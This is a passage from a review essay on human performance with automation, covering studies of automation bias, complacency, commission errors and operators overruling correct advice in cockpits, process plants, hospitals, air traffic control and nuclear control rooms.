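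Only four of the 16 participants had worked as process operators. With practice, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Four days of data can't show whether times would be even shorter for operators with years of experience, or whether the gap between manual and automatic control would persist.

### The simulator study with licensed crews

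The lack of professionals was also a weakness of the meta-analysis. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students, and that one of those four had military personnel do a task outside their expertise. In the study of air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no effect on any measure.

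Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant as seen from its control room. A computerised procedure system gave them one of four degrees of help, from none to extensive. Early in each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The crew had to isolate it by closing a second valve. Later disturbances, including an automatic reactor shutdown, opened the relief system and exposed the stuck valve again.

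The lumberjack effect, in which more automation leaves operators less able to cope when it fails, did not appear. Crews with more automation handled the valve failure no worse than crews with less, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation.

In a reply published the same year, Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study with real operators but denied that it tested their model. Their main objection was that the model predicts trouble when the automated aid breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas in the study a valve in the plant failed and the aid did not. A working aid could well help a crew manage a broken valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could compare how much automation helps in normal running with how much it harms performance when it fails.

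Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues noted that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews per condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings did point to more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts.

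Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the complaint about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but they still found no effect on response time or task performance. They gave less weight to the operators' ratings, because an unfamiliar tool can feel awkward without making anyone perform worse.

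The objection about what failed is harder to dismiss. The study is good evidence that a trained crew can still notice a fault in the plant when a procedure is automated. It is much weaker evidence on whether the crew would notice if the procedure system itself skipped a step or performed one that was not in the plan. The meta-analysis cannot answer that question for trained crews either, because so few of its participants were professionals working in their own field.

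### What counts as an automation failure

In 2024, the argument widened to what "automation failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification based partly on airline accidents, and fifteen commentaries followed. In the simplest type of failure, the automation loses a function, for example because its power supply or an instrument fails. In what they called a systemic failure, the automation may run as designed, but on bad sensor data, outside the conditions it was built for, or while hiding a broken component. They grouped hidden modes and misleading displays separately, as breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation.

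They suspected that laboratory experiments relied too heavily on sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. A commentary by Kanaan and Donmez partly supported them. It drew on a review of 164 driving studies and found a narrow range of failures, with only two studies using a systemic failure. In another commentary, Loft pointed out that failures occur at random in most experiments, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in the field often learn when it is likely to fail, which should help them judge when to look more closely.

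The definition affects what the earlier results mean. If a bad sensor leads the gas plant's controller to divert flow, an engineer could say the controller worked correctly with the data it had, while the operator would probably say it failed. In the nuclear simulator study, the stuck valve also kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, so the crews may have experienced an automation failure even though the system's software had no fault.

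In her commentary, Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, renewed the criticism of the 2020 study, and its authors rejected her points at length. Neither side has shown that the other's results are wrong, and the exchange did not narrow their disagreement over how far laboratory findings apply to control rooms. A correct departure from the plan is not a failure under any of these definitions. If the controller diverts the flow because the vessel really is failing, the operator still has to notice the diversion, and experiments built around failures don't measure how well people do that.

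### Automated procedures in nuclear experiments

These questions arise in nuclear control rooms with computer-based procedures because the software can carry out the plan as well as display it. Under management by consent, the software performs a step only after the operator approves it, while under management by exception it proceeds unless the operator intervenes.

Schreck and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025). Students with no nuclear experience worked alone through an emergency procedure. Overall workload was low in both conditions, at 22 points out of 100 with consent and 25 with exception, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time pressure was clearly higher with exception, at 28 points against 19, presumably because the software set the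 pace. Yet participants responded faster to a secondary task with exception, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5.

Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, report two similar experiments for the NRC, in which each participant acted as a reactor operator in a three-person crew. More automation did not reliably reduce workload, and in some scenarios management by exception increased it, particularly on the simpler tasks. Responses were faster only in some cases. The designs are so alike that the two publications may share some data, so they should not count as fully independent evidence. The results still cast doubt on the assumption that automating the steps leaves operators more attention for noticing what the software does.

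A French experiment in 2002 had clearer results. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed it in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) and found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient. They found no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures. The reported statistics also suggest that there were only about six participants, too few to rule out an effect.

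The same presentation describes a 2009 simulator study in which automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power, while operators who had never worked with such a system stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for crews that had fallen out of the loop, using performance scores, video, interviews and a button that an expert observer pressed when a crew seemed lost. They flagged 17 of 144 cases as probable, but after experts examined those cases, the researchers concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was absent. The study was exploratory and varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty at the same time, so it can't show that highly automated plants are safe from the problem.

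## Following the system when it is wrong

An operator who notices a departure from the plan still has to judge whether the departure is justified. If a bad sensor misled the gas plant's controller and the operator accepts the controller's message, the operator has made a commission error. Even an operator who sensibly follows a reliable system will make a few of these errors. Researchers have mostly studied a more puzzling kind, in which people followed the system even though the evidence against it was in view or one click away.

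### How a commission error forms

An operator who gets an alarm without advice has to collect readings, think of possible causes and rule them out. With advice, the operator starts with a conclusion and uses the readings to check it. Suppose a diagnostic program attributes a low flow to a leak. The operator looks at the flow meter, sees that the flow is low, and stops there. But a blocked filter would also have reduced the flow. The operator could have told the two apart by checking the pressure upstream of the filter, which falls with a leak and rises with a blockage.

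Layton, Smith and McCoy found this kind of narrowing in a 1994 study of airline pilots, who replanned flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a computer tool. In the simplest version, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, they could also set constraints and have the computer find a route that met them. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route unprompted. When that proposal was poor, the pilots who received it tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose a poor plan.

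People can also follow a wrong system after looking at a reading that contradicts it. They may notice the conflict and decide that the system is right, or they may look at the reading without taking it in. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested about two dozen airline pilots in a simulated automated cockpit. At one point, the warning display showed an engine fire while the engine's own readings stayed normal and the other fire warnings stayed silent. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one further sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

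These false memories are a problem for accident investigators, who often rely on what operators remember checking. The pilots may not have imagined the extra signs before acting, because a false memory can also form later, when a person tries to explain a decision. Shutting down an engine that may be on fire is also a cautious choice in an airliner that can fly on the other one. Some of the pilots may have thought that shutting down an engine needlessly was much better than ignoring a fire.

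*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which caution explains less of the operators' behaviour. Pilots had to deal with ice on either the wing or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots with either aid did better than pilots with none when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

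### An aid that students did not especially trust

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early experiment with an unaided comparison group in 1999. Skitka describes what appears to be the same study in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a personal computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

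Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Skitka gives no baseline for the commission errors because unaided students had no instructions to follow, but one can be worked out from the overall scores. Subtracting the score on the 88 ordinary events from the score on all 100 leaves the score on the 12 events where the monitor failed. Unaided students got about 11.8 of those right and aided students about 5.6. The unaided group got only 82% of the ordinary events right, so the other 12 may have been unusually easy to spot, which makes the aided group's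 many errors more surprising.

The students underestimated the monitor's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive trust does not seem to explain why they followed it when it was wrong. Perhaps they followed it despite their doubts because the joystick task needed constant attention and an instruction was quicker to carry out than to check. The monitor still helped overall, with aided students responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for unaided students, because they gained more on the ordinary events than they lost on the rest.

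### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated process plant

Manzey and colleagues used a task much closer to control-room work. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Software kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values in range until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, and a master alarm came on. The students then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the affected part of the system stable by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, they had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

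The students trained for several hours and had to pass a test on the faults and their symptoms. Fourteen then worked without help, and the other 42 received one of three aids. One aid named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Students checked by clicking on the relevant tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its value for ten seconds.

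The aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then got the next one wrong, and 18 of the 42 students using them ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the middle one and 36% with the most automated. These differences are too small to mean anything in groups of 14, so they neither support nor refute the icing study's finding that advice on what to do is more dangerous than a diagnosis alone.

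Across all 19 faults, the aided students still made fewer wrong diagnoses than the unaided students, about 0.4 each compared with 1.7. While the aid was working, the aided students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, whereas the unaided group got about 9% wrong. If 43% of students always followed a wrong diagnosis, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before it caused as many errors as it prevented. In a real plant, however, the one fault the aid gets wrong may matter more than the other 18 combined.

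*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared a wrong aid with a missing one in a process-control experiment. Two groups first worked through several trials with an aid that was always right, while a control group worked without an aid throughout. Then, without warning, one of the aided groups received a wrong diagnosis and the other received none. Losing the aid slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but a wrong diagnosis reduced their accuracy much more.

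That result depends on people being able to tell when the aid is missing. When a program that normally names every fault names none during an alarm, the operator knows that they must make the diagnosis themselves. Many control-room systems report only problems, so when one misses a problem, nothing appears to be wrong. Breast-cancer screening has the same difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnosis, describes a study in which ten experienced readers examined 60 screening cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, but it suggests that missing advice can do as much harm as wrong advice when nobody can see that it is missing.

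### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Many of the students who made wrong repairs in the life-support experiment had checked the readings. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped at least one, so incomplete checking could explain only their errors.

When the diagnosis was correct, the students who caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When a reading contradicted the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare the behaviour of those who missed it to "looking but not seeing", in which a person looks at something without registering it.

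They ran a second experiment to test the idea, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what they had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. The remaining student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

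The researchers attributed these four failures to a lack of attention, but the students' expectations could explain them about as well. Three of the four students remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low, and the wrong diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal flow. They may have paid some attention and seen what they expected, much as Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire. There are too few cases to tell which happened.

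Students seem to have rarely overruled the evidence deliberately in favour of the aid, since only one in the second experiment clearly did so. Most of the errors happened earlier, while the students were collecting and reading the evidence. In a control room, a log of the screens an operator opened therefore can't establish that they checked the system's claim. Asking the operator what the pressure reading was may be more informative.

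### The attentional account

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains most automation bias in the same way as complacency. An operator whose attention has shifted towards other work misses unannounced failures, and for the same reason checks the system's recommendations too little or without paying proper attention.

The theory includes a feedback loop. Each time the system turns out to be right, a careful check looks like wasted effort, and the operator checks a little less carefully the next time. Because the system is usually right, this usually does no harm, and it becomes a habit. Noticing a failure makes the operator check more carefully.

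Drifting attention accounts for much of the evidence. Students who doubted their monitor could still obey it, since attention can drift even in people who don't believe the system is infallible. It also explains why an aid that gives a wrong diagnosis does more harm than one that visibly gives none. Operators who see that the diagnosis box is empty know to start paying attention, but they get no such warning from a wrong diagnosis because it looks exactly like a right one.

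The second life-support experiment also tested the loop, with mixed results. Only half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The final wrong diagnosis came after either five or 20 correct ones.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier wrong diagnosis** | 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice | 3 of 22 |
| **One earlier wrong diagnosis** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

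An early failure made a clear difference, as the theory predicts. In the longer sessions, students who had seen one went on checking 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. This result is relevant to how plants train operators. The loop predicts more errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but the data don't show this. If anything, there were fewer among students who had never seen the aid fail. The numbers are small, and 20 diagnoses in an afternoon are a poor substitute for two years on shift, so the loop may still operate over longer periods.

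Earlier experiments on monitoring found complacency only when people had other tasks to do, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found large effects with a single task. In the study, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed lists of medicines on a simulated hospital system. In some scenarios, the system raised a false alert about a safe medicine and failed to flag a dangerous one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong. They also had a drug reference on screen and were told to believe it if it disagreed with the system.

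Participants left out the safe medicine in 64% of the scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7% of those with no alerts. They also missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of the false-alert scenarios, compared with 49% of those with no alerts. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no reliable difference to either error. So people can make these errors without competing work, at least when they are judging a recommendation and not waiting for something to fail. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of verifying the advice matters more, although their attempt to vary the complexity of the task had no effect.

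The students may have made more commission errors because they were being cautious. A student who sees a warning about a drug may reasonably feel that withholding the drug is the safer mistake, even when they have a reference to check. The same reasoning applies to a plant operator who responds to a false warning with an unnecessary but safe shutdown, but not to one who keeps a machine running because the system wrongly recommends it.

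### How researchers count commission errors

Many studies record a person's judgement before and after they see the system's advice. They then count the cases in which a correct first judgement changes to match wrong advice, which Campagner and colleagues call detrimental over-reliance and reviews of medical studies call a negative consultation. Unlike a count of wrong final answers, this method excludes people who were already wrong before seeing the advice.

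*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with an AI system's prediction on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, participants replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one that matched the AI's. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a wrong judgement. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good in judging which side of the threshold a sample fell on, although the estimates moved closer to the true percentages on average.

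That 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The choice of denominator can change the figure a great deal, so a supplier could quote a low rate and a critic a high one for the same mistakes. Suppose an operator judges 100 cases and the system is wrong in 20 of them. The operator is right at first in 15 of those 20, but switches to the system's wrong answer in six. Those six mistakes are 6% of all cases, 30% of the cases with wrong advice, and 40% of the cases in which the advice could have overturned a correct judgement.

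*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants looked at an aircraft for a few seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

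Across all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The rate among people who started with the right answer was probably higher, because the trials with wrong advice appear to include some in which the participant had already picked the wrong answer.

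Changes of mind are also an imperfect sign of the system's influence. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give different answers even without advice. Every pathologist in the study had the AI the second time, so we can't tell how many of the 38 errors would have happened without it. Counting errors by a threshold also misses many changes. A pathologist who moves from 30% to 20% under the AI's influence crosses the threshold and is counted as making an error, while one who moves from 70% to 50% is not, despite changing twice as much. On average, the final estimates gave a weight of about 0.55 to the pathologist's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's.

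The method's biggest gap for control rooms is that it needs people to make a judgement before they see the system's advice. At the gas plant, the operator has no opinion about the vessel until the controller's message arrives, so there is nothing for the message to overturn. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites evidence that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view. If so, experiments that ask for a judgement first will tend to underestimate how often operators follow wrong advice. These experiments also leave out omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge of their own design.

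### Experts, and people with nothing at stake

Most of these participants were students, and none was responsible for a real patient or plant. The survey by Ziadeh and Knoche gives some support to the suspicion that this inflates the results. Among studies of AI systems that explain their advice, they counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have good reason to accept the computer's answer and move on. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on tasks resembling their own work. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

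This count of studies doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and the sorting is rough. The groups for the nine positive studies add up to ten. Most of the positive studies also asked people to predict an uncertain future, which is harder than diagnosing a present condition and may itself encourage reliance. Still, the pattern is plausible, and a control-room operator is much more like the experts than like the online workers.

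Lay participants may also have a good reason to follow wrong advice. In the aircraft study, members of the public got 52% of the practice trials right, where guessing would have given 50%, and the cadets got 77%. Someone who is close to guessing loses little by taking advice from a trained system, so calling that a bias seems harsh. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. But the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, so their military training may not be why they did better.

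Expertise does not always keep people from following a system when it is wrong, though. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
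|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong overstates the harm done by bad advice, because part of the drop comes from losing good advice. A fair comparison would use the same radiologists reading the same images unaided. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often experts are misled in a clinic, though it is strong evidence that they can be.

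Radiologists who received a wrong suggestion nearly one time in three had more opportunity to become suspicious than they would have had with a better system, so a high error rate does not obviously make people look more gullible. The first life-support experiment avoids this problem because the aid failed only once, but it measures only how people respond to a first failure.

The results for professionals vary too much for expertise alone to explain them. The pathologists rarely switched to the wrong side of the threshold, while the radiologists often gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong. Some of that difference arises because the two rates have different denominators. The pathologists had also made their own estimates beforehand. Their reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), averaged 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level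 scale of years in the job, or 0.18 between the least and the most experienced. Greater confidence in their unaided estimates also went with slightly less reliance. A ten-second countdown did not produce more wrong switches, but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. In the aircraft study, both the cadets and the comparable members of the public changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Operators may follow a wrong controller for much the same reasons they would follow a wrong colleague, although they can ask a colleague how sure they are.

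None of these experiments gave a licensed control-room crew a wrong recommendation about a plant they knew. The simulator study with nuclear crews came close, but the failure was in a valve rather than in the automated procedure. The pilots are probably the nearest comparison, since they were trained professionals working with instruments they used every day, and they followed false information in both cockpit studies. Control-room crews also have colleagues who can object, unlike the students who worked alone. A reasonable guess is that trained operators follow wrong advice less often than students do, and that they are most likely to follow it when it is plausible, the decisive reading is not on their screen, and they have not formed an opinion of their own before it arrives.

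## Overruling the system when it is right

An operator can also make the opposite of a commission error by overruling a system that is right. This happens when the gas plant's operator reverses a diversion that was protecting a failing vessel. Having a plan makes this error easier to make, because the operator knows why the plan makes sense and has probably worked that way many times, but may not be able to see the system's reasons.

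Most of the experiments come from air traffic control, where two aircraft on course to pass too close can usually be separated in several safe ways. Strategic conformance is how closely a system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. If controllers reject sound advice because it isn't what they would have done, they should accept it more often as strategic conformance rises.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

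Westin (2017) reports in *Strategic Conformance* an experiment he ran with Hilburn and Borst at the Shannon control centre in Ireland. The 16 participants had an average of 2.5 years of experience. Twelve controlled high-altitude traffic between airports, three were finishing their training for that work, and one worked in a tower.

In the first week, each controller solved 16 two-minute scenarios by hand. These were four versions each of four scenarios, which the researchers disguised by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice. In the last week, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's safe but different solution,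 such as one that turned the other aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds instead of 5.9, although they later told the researchers that they had not recognised them as theirs. The gap in acceptance, about 18 percentage points, is the best measure here of how much sound advice controllers reject because it differs from the way they work.

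More surprisingly, the controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions. This may reflect a prejudice against machines, but inconsistency could produce the same figure, and the experiment had no human adviser for comparison. If a controller repeats a solution only half of the time, always accepts advice that matches what they have in mind, and accepts half of the advice that does not, they will accept 75% of their own earlier solutions and a little over half of a colleague's. Those rates are close to the ones observed.

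Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, a busy operator will overrule fewer sound recommendations but will probably also accept more bad ones.

Rejecting advice did little harm in this experiment, because a controller who turned down one safe solution could choose another. The results show that people are less willing to accept an unfamiliar solution, but the experiment didn't measure how often a controller would reject the only solution that works, which is the more serious error in a plant.

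### Looking for the reason in very small groups

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three possible reasons for those rejections with 14 Swedish participants: controllers might be inconsistent, they might distrust advice from a machine, or the display might not show them enough to judge the advice.

To test consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same disguised conflict four times by hand. How consistent the controllers were depended on what counted as the same solution. Seven consistently steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. The controllers' stated preferences also differed from their actions. Seven had consistently made aircraft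 A pass behind aircraft B, yet when asked afterwards, nobody preferred that solution and four preferred the reverse. A system based on what controllers do could therefore give different advice from one based on what they say they prefer.

Five experienced controllers then received advice that the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to automation. They rejected only one of 20 recommendations, so the test could not show whether the source affected acceptance. Some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, which gave them little reason to refuse it. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions did not differ.

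The other nine participants were trainees, who used two versions of the display. They accepted 26 of 36 recommendations whichever display they had. They accepted 14 of the 18 that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not. The follow-up's groups of five and nine were too small to confirm or rule out an effect of the source or the display. However, its findings on consistency make inconsistency a plausible reason for at least some of the original rejections.

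### Personal, group and optimised advice

In a larger 2022 study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used advice from software instead of replays. They recruited 34 controllers and had usable data from 32, of whom 18 worked in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than the Irish group, averaging 21.3 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

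Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's habits, group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from an algorithm designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of controllers' habits. There was too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers worked out the personal advice from patterns in each controller's solutions.

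The advice also came with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the recommended heading, the next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added text that included the separation the system was aiming for. Controllers could accept or alter the advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it. Each controller saw two conflicts, A and B, nine times each, once for every combination of advice and explanation.

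| Site and conflict | Advice that controllers generally accepted as given | Advice that they often altered |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal | Optimised and group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Optimised |

Personal advice did well in Sweden but not in Italy. The optimised advice was also quite different at the two sites. In Italy, it came early, with a small turn and a target separation of about seven nautical miles. In Sweden, it came later, with a target of more than ten. The level of explanation had no overall effect on how controllers responded.

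Controllers' preferred separation explained more of how they responded. For each conflict, the researchers split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimised advice. The closer half generally responded better. For conflict B in Italy, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the separation as it was, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

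Each half in these comparisons has only seven or nine people. Seven measures, three levels of explanation, two conflicts and two sites allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The researchers list 11 significant ones, and ten favour the closer half. The measures are related to each other, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds, but it suggests that a controller may accept an unfamiliar manoeuvre if it leaves the margin they like. A plant operator might likewise reverse a sound diversion because it runs a vessel closer to its pressure limit than they would.

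Systems should not necessarily imitate their operators. Westin warns in the thesis that matching an operator's style can raise trust and acceptance regardless of the system's reliability. A system that copies its operator's habits also copies the operator's mistakes, so it is no longer an independent check. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew up guidelines from the 2022 study. They recommend that a system look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible.

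### When rejecting advice is not an error

A high rejection rate can partly reflect how people use a tool rather than stubbornness. In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed a NASA simulation from August 2012. Five radar controllers handled about 50% more traffic than usual in six 40-minute runs. When the software predicted a conflict, they could ask it for a solution, then use, change or cancel it.

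The controllers implemented 118 of the 258 usable solutions the software displayed, or 46%. They still rated their confidence in the tool at 5.5 out of 7 on average. They also asked for solutions about as often in the last runs as in the first, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought the advice was bad.

The researchers reviewed all 140 rejections on video. Most often, the controller then looked for a solution that moved the other aircraft. Others changed an aircraft's altitude when the software had proposed a turn, or left the conflict until they handed the aircraft to the next controller. Sometimes another controller's action resolved the conflict, or the conflict disappeared without anyone intervening. Homola and colleagues suspect that some controllers were using the software to explore the traffic and never meant to carry out every solution they requested.

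Controllers were also more likely to reject solutions that took more work to carry out. The route the software ranks highest may not be the best one once the controller's time is taken into account. About half of the aircraft could receive instructions by data link. For the rest, the controller had to give the instruction by radio and then enter the change by hand. Controllers rejected 74% of the solutions for radio-only aircraft and 47% of those for aircraft with a data link. They also rejected 75% of the solutions for aircraft under someone else's control, which required coordination, compared with 51% for their own.

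Aircraft came too close 15 times during the six runs. Controllers had tried the tool in two of those cases, but the researchers did not think its use had contributed to either. Nobody reran the traffic to see what the rejected solutions would have done, so these results don't prove that the rejections were right. Still, they mean a plant can't count every rejection as an error. If an operator asks a diagnostic program for three ways to stabilise a pressure and uses one, they have rejected two-thirds of its advice without overruling it.

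### Holding to a diagnosis in a nuclear control room

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports an existing view, and to discount evidence against it. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, looked for it in 2014 recordings of five licensed nuclear crews in a Norwegian simulator. The crews faced emergencies they could not handle well by following the written procedures alone.

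In one scenario, a small leak began in the second of the plant's three steam generators. A larger leak then began in the third and grew until it hid the signs of the smaller one. The crew needed to isolate both generators to cool the plant without releasing radioactive material. The evidence of the smaller leak was ambiguous, because radiation readings from the second generator could have been "shine", that is, radiation from the larger leak nearby.

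Only two crews identified both leaks. One kept several possibilities open, asked for samples and made sure it got the results. The other learned of the second leak from a field operator, played by the experimenters, who called the control room unprompted. Two more crews sent someone to take samples but never followed up. Some crews believed throughout that only one generator was damaged. They at first blamed shine for the readings from the third generator, then decided that the third was leaking and blamed shine for the readings from the second.

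In the other scenario, coolant was leaking inside the plant. The procedures did not require the crews to find the leaks, and two crews did not try. One thought there was a single minor leak, and the other thought there were too many places to look. Skipping the search saved them little time, since crews that did investigate went through the procedures at a similar speed.

The researchers also suspected misapplied expertise, in which people rely on habits that suit a different situation. The simulator represented a plant in a different country from the crews' own, and not looking for the leaks might have been sensible at home. This explanation is untested. The study is exploratory, and the researchers knew the right answers when they interpreted the crews' behaviour, which makes it easier to misread an ordinary mistake as bias.

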